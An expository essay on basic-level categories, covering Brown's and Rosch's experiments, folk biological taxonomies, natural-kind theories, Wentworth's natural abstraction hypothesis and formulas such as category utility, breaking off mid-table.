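# Basic-level categories and whether other minds would share them

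## What basic-level categories are and what the first experiments found

In cognitive psychology, a basic-level category is a category of medium breadth, such as dog, chair or car, that people favour when they name, learn about and recognise things. Any object belongs to many categories. A boxer asleep on a lawn is also a dog, a mammal, an animal and a living thing, but a passer-by asked what is on the lawn would almost certainly say "a dog".

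Psychologists have studied this preference since the late 1950s, and they still disagree about its cause. Things in the world may fall into groups of about that size that any attentive mind would notice. Or "dog" may suit creatures with human eyes, hands and purposes, and a different mind might prefer a broader or narrower category. The answer bears on how people in other cultures, animals and artificial systems are likely to sort objects.

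A taxonomy is a set of categories nested by class inclusion. For example, every kitchen chair is a chair, and every chair is a piece of furniture. The basic level is the level people favour in naming, learning and recognising things, in this example chair. A broader category, such as furniture, is called superordinate, and a narrower one, such as kitchen chair, is called subordinate. This three-level scheme is a simplification. As Noba's *Categories and Concepts*, an introductory textbook chapter, points out, wire-haired terriers are a category below dogs, living things are a category above mammals, and a chain like brown bear, bear, mammal, vertebrate, animal, entity has six levels.

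### Brown's question

Roger Brown, who studied how children learn to talk, was perhaps the first to ask why people call a thing by one name rather than another. Brown (1958), in *How Shall a Thing Be Called?*, took the dime in his pocket as an example. The dime is also money, a metal object, a thing, a 1952 dime, and one particular 1952 dime with its own scratches. An adult naming it for a small child will say "dime" or perhaps "money", and rarely anything else. Brown had listened to many adults naming things for children, and their choices were so uniform that he could predict them from what he would say himself.

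He tried two obvious explanations and found both inadequate. The first was that adults choose the shortest name because they believe children can't manage long ones. This explains why they say "dog" rather than "quadruped", but not why everybody calls a pineapple a "pineapple" when "fruit" is shorter. The second was that adults choose the most common word, but "fruit" is also more common in print. "Pineapple" would surely be more common if one counted only the occasions when somebody is naming a pineapple, but nobody had made such counts, and inferring them from how people name pineapples would make the explanation circular. Even a real count would not explain why one name had become more common than the others.

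Brown proposed that the usual name for a thing lies at the "level of usual utility", where it groups things as people need to group them. In a shop, one dime is as good as another but quite different from a nickel, so buyers and sellers use the word "dime". Likewise, people say "spoon" because they treat spoons as interchangeable with each other but not with forks. Different groups of people need different distinctions, so they can favour different levels for the same thing. A dog whose family calls him Prince is just "a dog" to the neighbours. Brown thought that if everyone collected coins, parents would have to teach children to pick out individual dimes.

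Brown applied the same reasoning to the order in which children learn words. A child's vocabulary often starts at a middle level of abstraction and spreads in both directions. Many people supposed that it grows only from the concrete to the abstract, as when children say "apple" before "fruit", but children also say "fish" before "perch" and "car" before "Chevrolet". Brown warned against inferring too much about children's minds from this, because adults supply the words. A child who calls every four-legged creature "dog" has formed a very broad category, but the parents respond by teaching the child to use the word only for dogs, not by offering "quadruped". So the order in which children learn words may mostly reflect how adults talk.

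Brown reported no experiments, and he left it fairly open what makes a level useful. He did hold that perception doesn't force people to group dogs, flowers or insects in any one way, though he made an exception for manufactured things such as coins.

### Shared features, movements and shapes

Eighteen years later, Eleanor Rosch and her team at Berkeley argued nearly the opposite in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976), and ran twelve experiments in support. They started from the fact that features come in bundles. A feature is any property of a thing that a mind can detect or know about; the early papers call it an "attribute". Creatures with feathers are more likely than creatures with fur to have wings, and things that look like chairs are more likely than things that look like cats to be good for sitting on. Rosch and colleagues called this the correlational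 structure of the environment. They proposed that the basic level is the broadest level at which categories still match these bundles of features. They expressed this in terms of cue validity, the probability that a thing belongs to a category given that it has a certain feature, but conceded in a footnote that a true probability would always favour the broadest category.

Morris and Murphy (1990) later described the project, in *Converging operations on a basic level in event taxonomies*, as having two aims. The first was to find out whether some level of a taxonomy best combines breadth with information. The second was to show that people do better with categories at that level when perceiving, sorting or naming things.

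For the first aim, the team drew up nine taxonomies from common English nouns: musical instruments, fruit, tools, clothing, furniture, vehicles, trees, fish and birds. Each had one broad name, three intermediate names and six narrow ones, for 90 names in all. Furniture, for example, divided into tables, lamps and chairs, and chairs into kitchen chairs and living-room chairs. In the main feature-listing task, 200 students each received nine names, all from the same level, and had less than two minutes per name to write down every feature that came to mind. Twenty students saw each name, and a feature counted only if at least six of them wrote it down. The table gives the average number of qualifying features per name at each level for five of the nine taxonomies.

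| Taxonomy | Broad name (furniture, bird) | Middle names (chair, sparrow) | Narrow names (kitchen chair, song sparrow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 3 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| Clothing | 3 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Vehicle | 4 | 8.7 | 11.2 |
| Fish | 6 | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| Bird | 11 | 14.7 | 15.3 |

For furniture, clothing and vehicles, the number of listed features rose sharply from the broad name to the middle ones, but only a little from there to the narrower ones. Seven judges then checked the lists, and the team added or removed a feature only when all seven agreed. This left furniture with no features. Chair had legs, a seat, a back and arms, and it held people. Kitchen chair added nothing, and living-room chair added only that it was large and soft and had a cushion.

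The team assumed that a narrow category keeps every feature of the broader ones above it, which Morris and Murphy call a forced inheritance rule. The feature counts in the checked lists therefore could not fall as the categories got narrower, and the subordinate level always has the longest list. The evidence for a basic level is the bend in the curve of these counts, after which extra detail brings few extra features. The curve bends less sharply for vehicles than for furniture, and readers can reasonably differ about how sharp a bend must be to count as a basic level.

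The students had worked from names, so their lists might have reflected how people store words. As a check, two paid helpers each described 20 actual examples of nine kinds of thing, in their homes, in supermarkets and hardware stores, and from books of birds. Two people is a small sample, but every feature on the judges' lists appeared in both sets of descriptions, with only about one addition per category.

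The next experiment looked at body movements instead of features. Students described, in as much detail as they could, the muscle movements they make when they use or deal with an object. Two students' movements counted as the same only if both mentioned the same body part doing the same thing at the same point in the sequence, so bending the knees to sit down did not match bending them later to put one's feet on a desk. At least four students had to mention a movement for it to count. For furniture as a whole, they agreed on only one movement, scanning it with the eyes. The average was 11.7 for tables, lamps and chairs, and 12.3 for their subordinates. For vehicles, the figures at the three levels were 1, 18.0 and 18.2. The contrast between the large gain at the basic level and the small gain below it is much sharper than it was for features. This makes sense because there is no single way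 to use furniture, but people sit on a kitchen chair in much the same way as on other chairs.

Both tasks depended on language, so Rosch and colleagues also compared the outlines of objects, which did not. They collected at least 100 pictures of each of 16 kinds of thing, from shoes and trucks to cats and sofas, discarded the unusable ones, picked four of each kind at random, and traced their outlines at a standard size and angle. They then overlaid pairs of outlines and computed the ratio of the area the two shared to the area they did not. In 15 of 16 comparisons, things of the same basic-level kind overlapped more than things that shared only a superordinate. For example, two shirts overlapped more than a shirt and a shoe. The team could test subordinates for only six of the kinds. In five of those, things of the same subordinate kind overlapped more than things that shared only a basic-level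 kind, but the increase was far smaller.

If all chairs have roughly the same shape, an average of two chairs ought to look like a chair. The team drew such averages by running a new line midway between two outlines, and asked 40 students to assign each of 32 drawings to one of eight broad categories. Half the students saw averages of two things of the same basic kind. They chose the right broad category for 27 of the 32, where guessing would have given 4, and named 25 correctly at the basic level. The other half saw averages of two different kinds, such as a chair and a bed. They got 11 right, but only because some drawings still resembled one of the originals. When students could recognise neither original, they did no better than chance, so furniture seems to have no average shape.

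### Recognition, children and language

The remaining eight experiments served the second aim. In one, 80 students saw a card for a fifth of a second through a mask of coloured shapes and had to say which side of it a picture was on. When they first heard a basic-level name, such as "chair", they were right 90% of the time. They did about as well with a subordinate name (88%), but a superordinate name (69%) was no better than no name. In a related experiment, participants judged whether two pictures were identical. Hearing the basic-level name in advance cut the time for a correct "same" from 601 to 554 milliseconds, while hearing the superordinate name gave no benefit. Rosch and colleagues concluded that "chair" is about the broadest word from which people can form a usable mental image. Students who said they could picture furniture were actually picturing a chair or some symbol of their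 own.

In these two experiments subordinate names worked as well as basic ones, as one would expect if a kitchen chair looks like a chair. A recognition experiment did find a difference between them. Forty-five students, in three groups, heard a name, saw a picture half a second later, and pressed a key to say whether the name fitted. One group heard only superordinate names, another only basic ones, and the third only subordinate ones. Correct "yes" answers took an average of 535 milliseconds for basic names, 591 for superordinate names and 659 for subordinate names. The team guessed that people first identify the thing as a chair, then infer that it must be furniture, and have to look for further details to tell what sort of chair it is.

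Students in that experiment never had to make a fine distinction to reject a wrong name. A student who saw a chair might hear "apple" but not "table". The students had also practiced twice on the same 18 pictures. Neither point explains away the 56-millisecond gap between "chair" and "furniture", but a faster key press doesn't necessarily mean earlier recognition, and later timing studies have challenged the claim that basic-level recognition comes first.

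The team tested children with sorting tasks. An experimenter put three photographs on the floor and asked the child to point to the two that were the same kind of thing. In some trios the matching pair belonged to one basic-level category, such as two cats shown with a car. In others the pair shared only a superordinate category, such as a car and a motorcycle shown with a cat. Three-year-olds were right 99% of the time on the basic-level trios and 55% of the time on the superordinate ones. Four-year-olds were right 96% of the time on the superordinate trios. The results were similar when older children divided 16 pictures into four groups, a harder task. Nearly every child in kindergarten and first grade sorted the pictures correctly when the groups were shoes, chairs, cars and faces, but only half did when the groups were clothing, furniture, vehicles and people.

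The three-year-olds sorted 99% of the basic-level trios correctly but gave the right name for only 65% of them. Rosch and colleagues took this as evidence that the children weren't just putting together things that had the same name. The experiment is less able to rule out that the children were using broader categories, because the odd one out in the basic-level trios always came from a different superordinate category. A child could put two cats together and leave out the car because the cats looked more alike, without distinguishing cats from dogs at all. The theory says that members of a basic-level category look alike, and this is partly why the basic-level trios were easy, but the result can't show that children draw the basic-level boundary before any broader one.

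The most one-sided results came from a naming task. Students wrote names under colour pictures from all nine taxonomies and, according to Noba, produced 1,595 basic-level names, 14 subordinate names and one superordinate name. The team varied the other pictures in the packet, so that sometimes "furniture" would have been enough to pick out a picture, and sometimes the student needed "kitchen table" to tell it from a dining-room table. Students wrote "table" either way. Word frequency does not explain this, because the superordinate word was more common in print in nine of the 15 cases the team could check, as with Brown's pineapple. Ignorance of the other names does not explain it either, at least for manufactured things, because other students from the same population made no mistakes with the superordinate names and almost none with the subordinate names of furniture, tools, clothes and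 the like.

Children also used mostly basic-level names. In the recorded speech of Sarah, a child whose early talk Brown had studied, almost all the first nouns for things in the nine taxonomies were basic-level names. Thirty three-year-olds who named pictures produced 270 names, and all but one were at the basic level. Even their wrong answers were basic-level names. A child who misnamed the grapes, for example, was likely to say "blueberries". Brown's warning applies here, because children repeat what adults say to them. Rosch and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that if adults talk to children mostly in basic-level words, that supports their case too. It does support the claim that adults favour the basic level, but it tells us less about what a child would do without the adults.

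The last experiment, which the team called quite speculative, concerned American Sign Language. The team reported that it had fewer fixed signs for concrete objects than English had words, although deaf and hearing Americans lived among the same objects. If a language needs basic-level names most, they should be the least likely to be missing from a smaller vocabulary. Penny Boyes-Braem, the fluent signer on the team, interviewed three deaf native signers and a hearing linguist. For the manufactured things and fruit, she found consistent signs for 90% of the basic-level categories, 33% of the superordinates and 8% of the subordinates. A sign counted if any one of the four informants thought it existed. Four informants are few and this rule was generous, but it was the same at every level.

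### Trees, fish and birds

Rosch and colleagues expected the basic level for plants and animals to be the rank of oak, trout and sparrow, but one of their results went against this. Anthropologists who study how people name plants and animals call this rank the folk genus, or generic species, and had already identified it as the favoured one. They call the broader rank of tree, fish or bird the life form. Brent Berlin, the most prominent of these anthropologists, had argued that oak and maple are natural groupings that anyone can see, and that names of this rank are the first plant names to appear as a language develops. Rosch and colleagues followed the anthropologists and put the folk genera in the middle row of their taxonomies, where they expected the basic level to be.

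Contrary to expectation, the students' responses put tree, fish and bird at the same level as chair, and oak, trout and sparrow at the same level as kitchen chair. Bird had 11 features, compared with 3 for furniture, and going down to cardinal, eagle and sparrow added fewer than four. On the checked list, sparrow added only "small" and "brown". Movements followed the same pattern, with 17 in common for fish in general and an average of 13.0 for bass, trout and salmon. The difference between the biological taxonomies and the others was statistically significant for both features and movements. Signers had signs for tree, fish and bird, but for only about a fifth of the nine folk genera.

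Rosch and colleagues considered two explanations. The first was that the anthropologists were wrong and folk genera are not distinct bundles of features. In a field guide to North American trees, the various oaks and maples overlap in tree shape, leaf shape and type of seed. Berlin answered privately that people who name the trees around them live in one place and meet only a few kinds of oak and maple. Those few oaks may be easy to tell from those few maples, even if the full range is not. The second explanation was that the students, who lived in a city, did not know much about trees and fish. The English language is some evidence for that. It has many single words for folk genera (oak, trout, eagle) but no comparable stock for kinds of chair or shirt, which suggests that English speakers once paid more attention to the difference between an oak and a maple than these students did.

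Rosch and colleagues favored ignorance as the explanation. They thought that living things probably have two possible basic levels, and that their students knew too little to use the lower one. This is plausible, although the students did know some of the lower-level names. On a test of names, they confused oaks with maples and made errors with all the fish, but they matched the names of the birds without a mistake. They could tell which bird was the sparrow, but they seem to have lacked other facts about sparrows. Rosch and colleagues asked whether a fish specialist would have listed enough features of trout and bass to move the basic level down. They admitted that they did not know, because they had not systematically varied their subjects' knowledge. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) later found that experts, in their own field, use subordinate names as often as basic ones.

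There is no reason to expect the basic level to be at the same height throughout a taxonomy, because it depends on both what particular people know and the features of particular objects. For the same Berkeley students, dog and cat were basic, and so were fish and bird, although zoologists treat dog as a much narrower category than bird. Rosch and colleagues attributed this to people knowing more about mammals than about other animals. They also expected exceptions within a single category. A penguin is so unlike most birds that people probably recognise it as a penguin before they recognise it as a bird, and they probably recognise a bean bag chair as a bean bag chair before they recognise it as a chair. Psychologists call the level at which someone first identifies a particular object the entry point, and it can differ from the basic level of the object's kind.

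### Four meanings and four questions

By the end of the 1976 paper the word "basic" covered several things that are logically separate. A basic-level category was:

- the one whose name people use most when they have a free choice;
- the one that people recognise an object as belonging to fastest;
- the one that children sort by and name first;
- the broadest one whose members still share many features, along with a shape and a way of using them.

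For furniture, tools and clothing, all of these identified the same level, which was the paper's main discovery. But the definitions don't guarantee this agreement, and it can fail with other subject matter. Morris and Murphy applied the same methods to events, using taxonomies such as meal, breakfast, quick breakfast. Three of their four results resembled the earlier ones for objects. Their students listed on average 6.1 component actions for the broad events, 8.0 for the middle ones and 8.4 for the narrow ones; after judges corrected the lists, the averages were 4.6, 11.9 and 12.3. People were fastest to recognise an action as part of an event when the event had its middle-level name, and they mostly chose middle-level names for short stories. But when other students rated how similar the stories were, the broad categories were the most distinct from one another, contrary to the earlier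 findings for objects, so this test alone would have put the basic level at the broad events. Morris and Murphy concluded that events do have a basic level, but one that is less sharp and less stable.

Rosch and colleagues thought the principle that categories form so as to differ from each other as much as possible was universal. They did not think that people everywhere have the same categories, since environments differ and so do people's interests in them. They also accepted that the features available to correlate depend on the animal. A dog smells things that no human can and uses its body differently, so it encounters different bundles of features. The differences must be greater still for a bat or a bee.

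The question of whether another mind would share basic-level categories can therefore be divided into the following four questions. This division is the text's own and does not come from Rosch or Brown.

1. Does the mind favour any level at all? A machine that stored every level of a taxonomy and retrieved each one equally quickly would have categories but no basic level.
2. If it favours one, is it the same level? A villager who says "oak" and a Berkeley student who says "tree" both have a favourite, and each could agree with the other that oaks are trees.
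3. Are the boundaries the same? A dog might have a category about as broad as chair whose members are all the things in the house that smell of one person. It would then have something like a basic level, in roughly the right place, with nothing in it that corresponds to a chair.
4. Can the mind learn human categories when somebody teaches them? Success here is the easiest kind of evidence to get and settles the least about the other three. A person can learn to sort stamps by the number of perforations along the edge, and do it without error, and still see stamps.

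## The view that the world's structure sets the basic level

The simplest reason to expect other minds to share these categories is that the categories exist in the world, and people discover them rather than invent them. Dogs resemble one another and differ from cats no matter who is looking, so any mind that has to deal with both should end up telling them apart. Rosch and her team held a version of this view, and anthropologists, philosophers and artificial intelligence researchers have defended other versions.

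### Bundles and gaps

Rosch and colleagues were arguing against an assumption then common in psychology and anthropology. They quoted the anthropologist Edmund Leach, who claimed in 1964 that a young child perceives the world as a continuum without separate things, and learns from adults to lay a grid over it. They replied that this view would be reasonable only if the world had no structure.

If animals differed in just ten yes-or-no features, such as feathers, fur, wings and a beak, there would be 1,024 possible combinations. In a world without structure, all of them would be equally common, having feathers would not make an animal any more likely to have a beak, and any way of dividing up the animals would be as good as any other. In the actual world most combinations never occur, and the platypus is famous for having a rare one, fur and a bill.

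The bundles of features therefore have gaps between them. A mind still has to settle how finely to divide things, and Rosch and colleagues described two conflicting considerations. Having many narrow categories lets it predict many features of a thing from any one of them, while having a few broad categories lets it ignore differences that don't matter. They argued that the basic level is the best compromise, since "chair" predicts far more features than "furniture" and almost as many as "kitchen chair".

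The world's structure gives good reason to think that some divisions are better than others for any mind that makes predictions, but weaker reason to single out one level. There are gaps between plants and animals, between birds and mammals, between dogs and cats, and arguably between greyhounds and bulldogs. The gaps a mind should use depend on how much it can remember and which differences matter to it. Rosch and colleagues wrote that an organism benefits from ignoring a difference that is irrelevant "for the purposes at hand". An organism with other purposes would ignore other differences. Rosch and colleagues called the idea that people make their basic divisions at the natural gaps a working assumption.

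### Local names and scientific species

If everyone can see the gaps between kinds, people who have never met should sort the same plants and animals into the same groups. Much of the early evidence comes from speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of highland Chiapas in Mexico. *Covert Categories and Folk Taxonomies* (Berlin, Breedlove and Raven, 1968) reported that about 80% of Tzeltal plant names fall under four life forms: trees, vines, grasses and herbs. The hierarchy below these life forms is shallow. One informant placed 166 kinds directly under "tree" and divided only 28 of them further.

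In the same study, the researchers also found groups that had no name. They wrote plant names on slips of paper and asked people to put similar plants together. One pile held two gourds, two squashes and a pumpkin. Tzeltal has no word for this group, but botanists put all five plants in a single tribe of the gourd family, and the Tzeltal know no other plants in that tribe. One informant picked the odd one out of every possible set of three, and he never separated the two gourds, or the pumpkin from the ordinary squash. If categories came only from a grid of names, as Leach thought, it would be hard to explain why people recognise a group they have never named.

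Tzeltal animal names have a similar structure. Hunn (1975), in *The Tenejapa Tzeltal Version of the Animal Kingdom*, counted 563 categories, of which 342 were folk genera and only six were life forms. People did not subdivide 84% of the folk genera, so most branches of the taxonomy stop at that rank. Hunn relied mainly on six people and pooled their knowledge to represent an imaginary "omniscient informant". The combined system has five kinds of robin, although no single person distinguished all five. Hunn also recognised folk genera partly by the form of their names. Rosch and colleagues had objected to this practice in earlier work because it identifies the favoured rank from language rather than by testing what people find easy.

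Berlin had not always thought that folk categories follow nature. According to Hunn, Berlin and his collaborators concluded in 1966 that folk and scientific classifications need not correspond, since folk categories serve particular needs such as getting food. Ralph Bulmer disagreed in 1970, based on his work on animal names in New Guinea, and by 1974 Berlin had come to agree with him. In his 1992 synthesis, *Ethnobiological Classification*, Berlin described tipping a basket of museum skins of Amazonian birds onto a table for his students to sort. Ludwig reports in *Indigenous and Scientific Kinds* that the students' piles matched one another, those of ornithologists, and those of the Huambisa and Aguaruna, who live in the forests the birds came from.

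Several studies have counted how many local categories match scientific ones. Jared Diamond made one of the first such counts in 1966, for the bird names of the Fore in New Guinea. *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification* (Wilson and Kemp, 2024) compared the folk genera of three unrelated languages with a bird checklist from 1974.

| Language or people | Organisms | Local categories that match | Reported by |
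|---|---|---|---|
| Fore, New Guinea | Birds | 85% of 110 | Ludwig |
| Tzeltal, Mexico | Plants | 61% (match to a species) | Ludwig |
| Tzeltal, Mexico | Animals | 44% to 92%, depending on method | Ludwig |
| Anindilyakwa, Australia | Birds | 71% of 77 | Wilson and Kemp |
| Tlingit, Alaska | Birds | 88% of 86 | Wilson and Kemp |
| Zapotec, Mexico | Birds | 75% of 68 | Wilson and Kemp |

These figures would be very surprising if people divided nature arbitrarily, but they are mostly evidence about where the boundaries lie. Wilson and Kemp count a local category as a match if it has the same members as any group on the checklist, whether species, genus or family. Two peoples could therefore both score 100% even if one named every species and the other named only families.

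Another worry is that the match could reflect perception the scientists shared with other people, since Linnaeus and his successors sorted birds largely by how they looked and behaved. Wilson and Kemp tested this by asking what best predicts whether two birds have the same local name. In all three languages, the 1974 checklist predicted this better than its 2023 edition, which draws on modern work on ancestry, and both did better than an evolutionary tree. Adding body measurements, such as mass and beak length, improved the predictions again. For example, the little eagle and the whistling kite belong to different families on the 1974 checklist, but they have a similar build and share a name in Anindilyakwa. Adding the measurements raised their predicted chance of sharing a name from 0.39 to 0.66.

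Wilson and Kemp conclude that human perception explains the match better than the objective structure of the world does, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The two editions of the checklist hardly differ on the simple count of perfect matches. The measurements also came from rulers and scales, not from people's judgments of similarity. They show that local names follow both the build and the ancestry of birds, and both are facts about the world. Human perception may explain why people classify birds by build, even if it did not create the groups they find.

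### What holds a bundle together

The philosopher Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds explains why many features occur together reliably rather than by coincidence. For Boyd, a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some set of causes keeps them together. No single property is essential, so a dog that has three legs and never barks is still a dog. Dogs share a body plan, a smell and a way of behaving because they descend from common ancestors, breed with each other and develop in similar ways. Since these causes continue to operate, someone who discovers that chocolate poisons a few dogs can expect it to poison other dogs.

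Boyd's account also gives the best reason to expect agreement between minds with different senses. As Wilson and Kemp point out, when features occur together, two observers can attend to different features and still reach nearly the same judgments of similarity. A dog may recognize cats by smell and a person by shape, but the same causes produce both features, so the dog and the person will pick out the same animals.

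This works only when the different features belong to the same bundle, and one animal can fit several bundles. The Itza' Maya of Guatemala class bats with birds. Ludwig lists many features that bats and birds typically share, including light bones, streamlined bodies, a high metabolism, similar enemies, and a role in spreading seeds, so the grouping need not be a mistake based on a single superficial one. These features go together because of how flying animals live, while the features that put bats with mammals go together because of descent. Both bundles are real, and people interested in the ecology of a forest have good reason to use the one that zoologists pass over. Ludwig therefore prefers a related account by the philosopher Matthew Slater, in which the key requirement is that some properties in a cluster reliably indicate the others. This allows different peoples to use different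 clusters, though it does not make every category equally good. The Tzeltal category *bol lu'* covers mushrooms that are inedible, poisonous or simply unknown, so knowing that a mushroom belongs to it is useful only for deciding not to eat it.

Chairs are a harder case than bats. Their features form a bundle because carpenters copy earlier chairs, customers want something to sit on, and human legs are a certain length. Chairs can therefore meet Boyd's conditions, but all these causes involve people. A visitor from another world could notice that Earth is full of objects with a raised flat surface and an upright back. It would have no use for another feature that Rosch and colleagues emphasised, that people can sit on them. For a snake, a chair is no better a seat than a log. Rosch and colleagues limited their claim about body movements to the objects of a given culture.

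The students in Berkeley gave the clearest results for furniture, tools and clothing, which is awkward for this view. If nature set the basic level, the results should be clearest for living things. But the students treated "tree" and "fish" as basic, rather than the folk genera, whose boundaries closely match scientific ones. The results for manufactured objects were probably clearer because people make objects to fit the categories they already have. Hardly anyone makes things halfway between a chair and a lamp, because few people would know what to do with them. The gap between chairs and lamps is real and any mind could detect it, but it exists because of human purposes.

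### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, who researches how to align AI with human values, has proposed the most general form of the view. His natural abstraction hypothesis makes three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, only a small amount of information about the system is relevant to things far away from it. A gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but almost all that matters for the rest of the machine is the gear's angle. The second claim is that the concepts people ordinarily use are compact summaries of this relevant information, and the third is that many kinds of mind would learn roughly the same ones. Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly empirical, and it could turn out to be false.

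One piece of evidence is that small children learn a new word from a handful of examples. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue in *Natural Latents* that children must therefore have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. This suggests that parents and children share a fairly small stock of candidate categories. But both also have human brains, so the evidence can't show that these categories come from the world alone.

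The paper's main purpose is to prove when one mind's concepts can be translated into another's. It concerns latent variables, which a mind does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Given two observations, X₁ and X₂, Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

The first, mediation, is that Λ accounts for everything the observations have to do with each other. For someone who already knows Λ, learning X₁ gives no further help in predicting X₂:

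P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The second, redundancy, is that either observation alone determines Λ, so there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. If X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated portions of the gas, measuring either portion gives the temperature, so redundancy holds. Once the temperature is known, the motions of the molecules in one portion give no further information about those in the other, so mediation holds. The bias of a loaded die mediates between two single rolls, but redundancy fails because one roll reveals very little about the bias. If each observation is instead a batch of 500 rolls, both conditions nearly hold.

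Suppose that two agents, Alice and Bob, have different latent variables. The theorem assumes that they divide what they see into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, that they make the same predictions about them, and that each agent's latent variable satisfies mediation. Then Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

Bob's variable satisfies mediation, so everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through it. If Alice can read her variable off either observation alone, it is part of what the two observations have in common, so Bob's variable must determine it. For the converse, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable can be a function of each only if she can read it off either observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

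The theorem also holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately, which matters because real cases rarely meet them exactly. But its assumptions are demanding. A person and a bat may not share any observations about which they make the same predictions, and some pairs of observations have no natural latent.

### Available and favoured categories

Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss basic-level categories, but one can apply their reasoning to a terrier standing behind a post, with only its head and hindquarters visible. Either end is enough to show that it is an animal and a dog, and, for someone who knows about breeds, a terrier. All three categories therefore satisfy redundancy. The first half of their proof implies that any mind whose latent variable fully explains how the two ends are related has the information to work out all three, but this gives no reason to prefer "dog"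 to "animal" or "terrier".

If anything, a more detailed description satisfies the mediation condition better. Someone who knows only that the animal is a dog can still learn about its tail by looking at its head, because a terrier's head makes a terrier's tail more likely. Knowing the breed leaves less to learn from the head, and knowing the breed, age and colour leaves less still. Bob could keep track of all these details, never use a separate category of dogs, and still satisfy every assumption of the theorem.

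Wentworth accepts that minds will not all use the same natural abstractions. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, and an alien with no interest in anything on the Earth's surface would probably have no concept of trees. He expects the options to be discrete, so a mind may have the concept of a tree or lack it, but won't have a slightly different version of it. He compares this to running different clustering programs on the same set of points. One program may find six clusters, another three and another two, but they won't produce a continuous range of groupings.

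The comparison suits his purpose of showing that minds can identify each other's concepts, but it also allows those minds to favour different levels. One mind may find six clusters in the data and another may find two, and both may be right, just as "oak" and "tree" are both good categories. The hypothesis could therefore be true of every category in a taxonomy without determining which level a given mind prefers, or whether it prefers one.

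To explain why a mind favours one level of the available categories, we must also assume that its capacity is limited. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents to be common in systems that can pass on only a limited amount of information, though they offer this only as an intuition. Rosch and colleagues relied on a similar idea when they said that a mind cannot keep track of every difference. But these limits belong to the mind, and they vary, so a mind with memory to spare has less reason to stop at "dog". To predict where a particular mind will stop, we need a way to weigh the extra predictions that a narrower category allows against the burden of having more categories. Rosch and colleagues did not provide one in their 1976 argument.

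## How a basic level can be computed from features

Psychologists have since proposed several formulas for weighing the two. Each formula scores every category from a list of objects and their features, and basic-level categories should score highest. If the structure of the world alone sets the basic level, "chair" should score higher than both "furniture" and "kitchen chair" without any facts about the person doing the sorting.

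### Adding up cue validities

Rosch and colleagues had already suggested one such score. They added up the cue validities of a category's features, so the score for "bird" includes the probability that a thing with wings is a bird and the probability that a thing with feathers is a bird. They pointed out that this sum is not itself a probability, so it need not favour the broadest category as a probability would.

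The psychologist Gregory Murphy objected in 1982 that cue validity favours the broadest category. *Explaining Basic Categories* (Corter and Gluck, 1992) illustrates his objection with wings. Every bird is an animal, so a thing with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as to be a bird. The same is true of feathers, beaks and every other feature of birds, so adding up these probabilities can't give "bird" a higher total than "animal".

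A small example will help compare this score with later ones. Suppose a shed contains two chairs, two lamps, two hammers and two saws. The chairs and lamps are furniture and the hammers and saws are tools, so there are two broad categories of four things and four middle categories of two. At the narrow level, each thing is the only member of its category, such as "kitchen chair". The members of each broad category share one feature that nothing else has, and the members of each middle category share three such features. Each thing also has one feature of its own. That makes 22 features in total, and each thing has five of them.

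Eleven of these features occur on furniture: the general one, three on chairs, three on lamps, and four that each belong to a single thing. Anything with one of these features is certainly furniture, so the summed cue validity of "furniture" is 11. For "chair", the three chair features and the two that each belong to a single chair count 1 each. A thing with the general furniture feature is a chair only half the time, so that feature adds 0.5, for a total of 5.5. The total for "kitchen chair" is 2.75. The broadest category therefore has the highest total, as Murphy said it would.

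Rosch and colleagues could avoid this problem because they meant features that all or most members of a category share. If only features shared by every member count, the scores from broad to narrow become 1, 3.5 and 2.75, and "chair" scores highest. But few features of real categories have no exceptions, so the rule also has to count features that only most members share. If a feature counts whenever at least half the members have it, the scores are 7, 5.5 and 2.75, and "furniture" scores highest again. Someone has to choose the cut-off, and that choice can change which level scores highest.

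The reverse probability, category validity, doesn't identify the basic level either. It is the probability that a thing has a feature given that it belongs to a category, and it tends to be higher for narrower categories because their members vary less. A robin is more likely to be able to fly than a bird in general, since some birds, such as penguins, can't fly.

### Category utility

In *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*, Gluck and Corter (1985) proposed a score called category utility, which needs no cut-off. It measures how much better someone can guess a thing's features after learning its category.

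The derivation starts with a person who knows nothing about a thing except how common each feature is. In experiments where people have to predict uncertain events, they tend to match their guesses to the frequencies. If 60% of newspapers have a picture on the front, such a person guesses "picture" 60% of the time. The guess has no connection with the particular newspaper, so the chance that the person guesses "picture" and there is one is 0.6 × 0.6, or P(f)². Someone who knows that the newspaper belongs to category C matches the frequency within C instead, and succeeds with probability P(f|C)². The difference between the two is the gain from knowing the category. Adding up the gains for all the features, and multiplying by how often a thing belongs to C, gives

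CU(C) = P(C) × Σ [P(f|C)² − P(f)²]

Corter and Gluck illustrate this with tabloids. Suppose that a third of newspapers are tabloids, that 90% of tabloids have a picture on the front, compared with 60% of all newspapers, and that all newspapers use black ink. The ink contributes nothing, because anyone could guess it without knowing the paper is a tabloid. The picture contributes 0.9² − 0.6² = 0.45, which is multiplied by the proportion of newspapers that are tabloids, one third, to give 0.15.

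For the things in the shed, the squared base rates of the 22 features add up to 1.375. Someone who knows that a thing is a chair can be sure of four features, and each of the two features that belong to only one of the chairs has a probability of 0.5. The squares of these probabilities add up to 4 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 4.5. Subtracting 1.375 leaves 3.125, and multiplying by 0.25, because a quarter of the things are chairs, gives a category utility of 0.781. The same calculation gives 0.688 for "furniture" and 0.453 for "kitchen chair", so the middle level, "chair", has the highest category utility.

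| Score | Broad (furniture) | Middle (chair) | Narrow (kitchen chair) |
|---|---|---|---|
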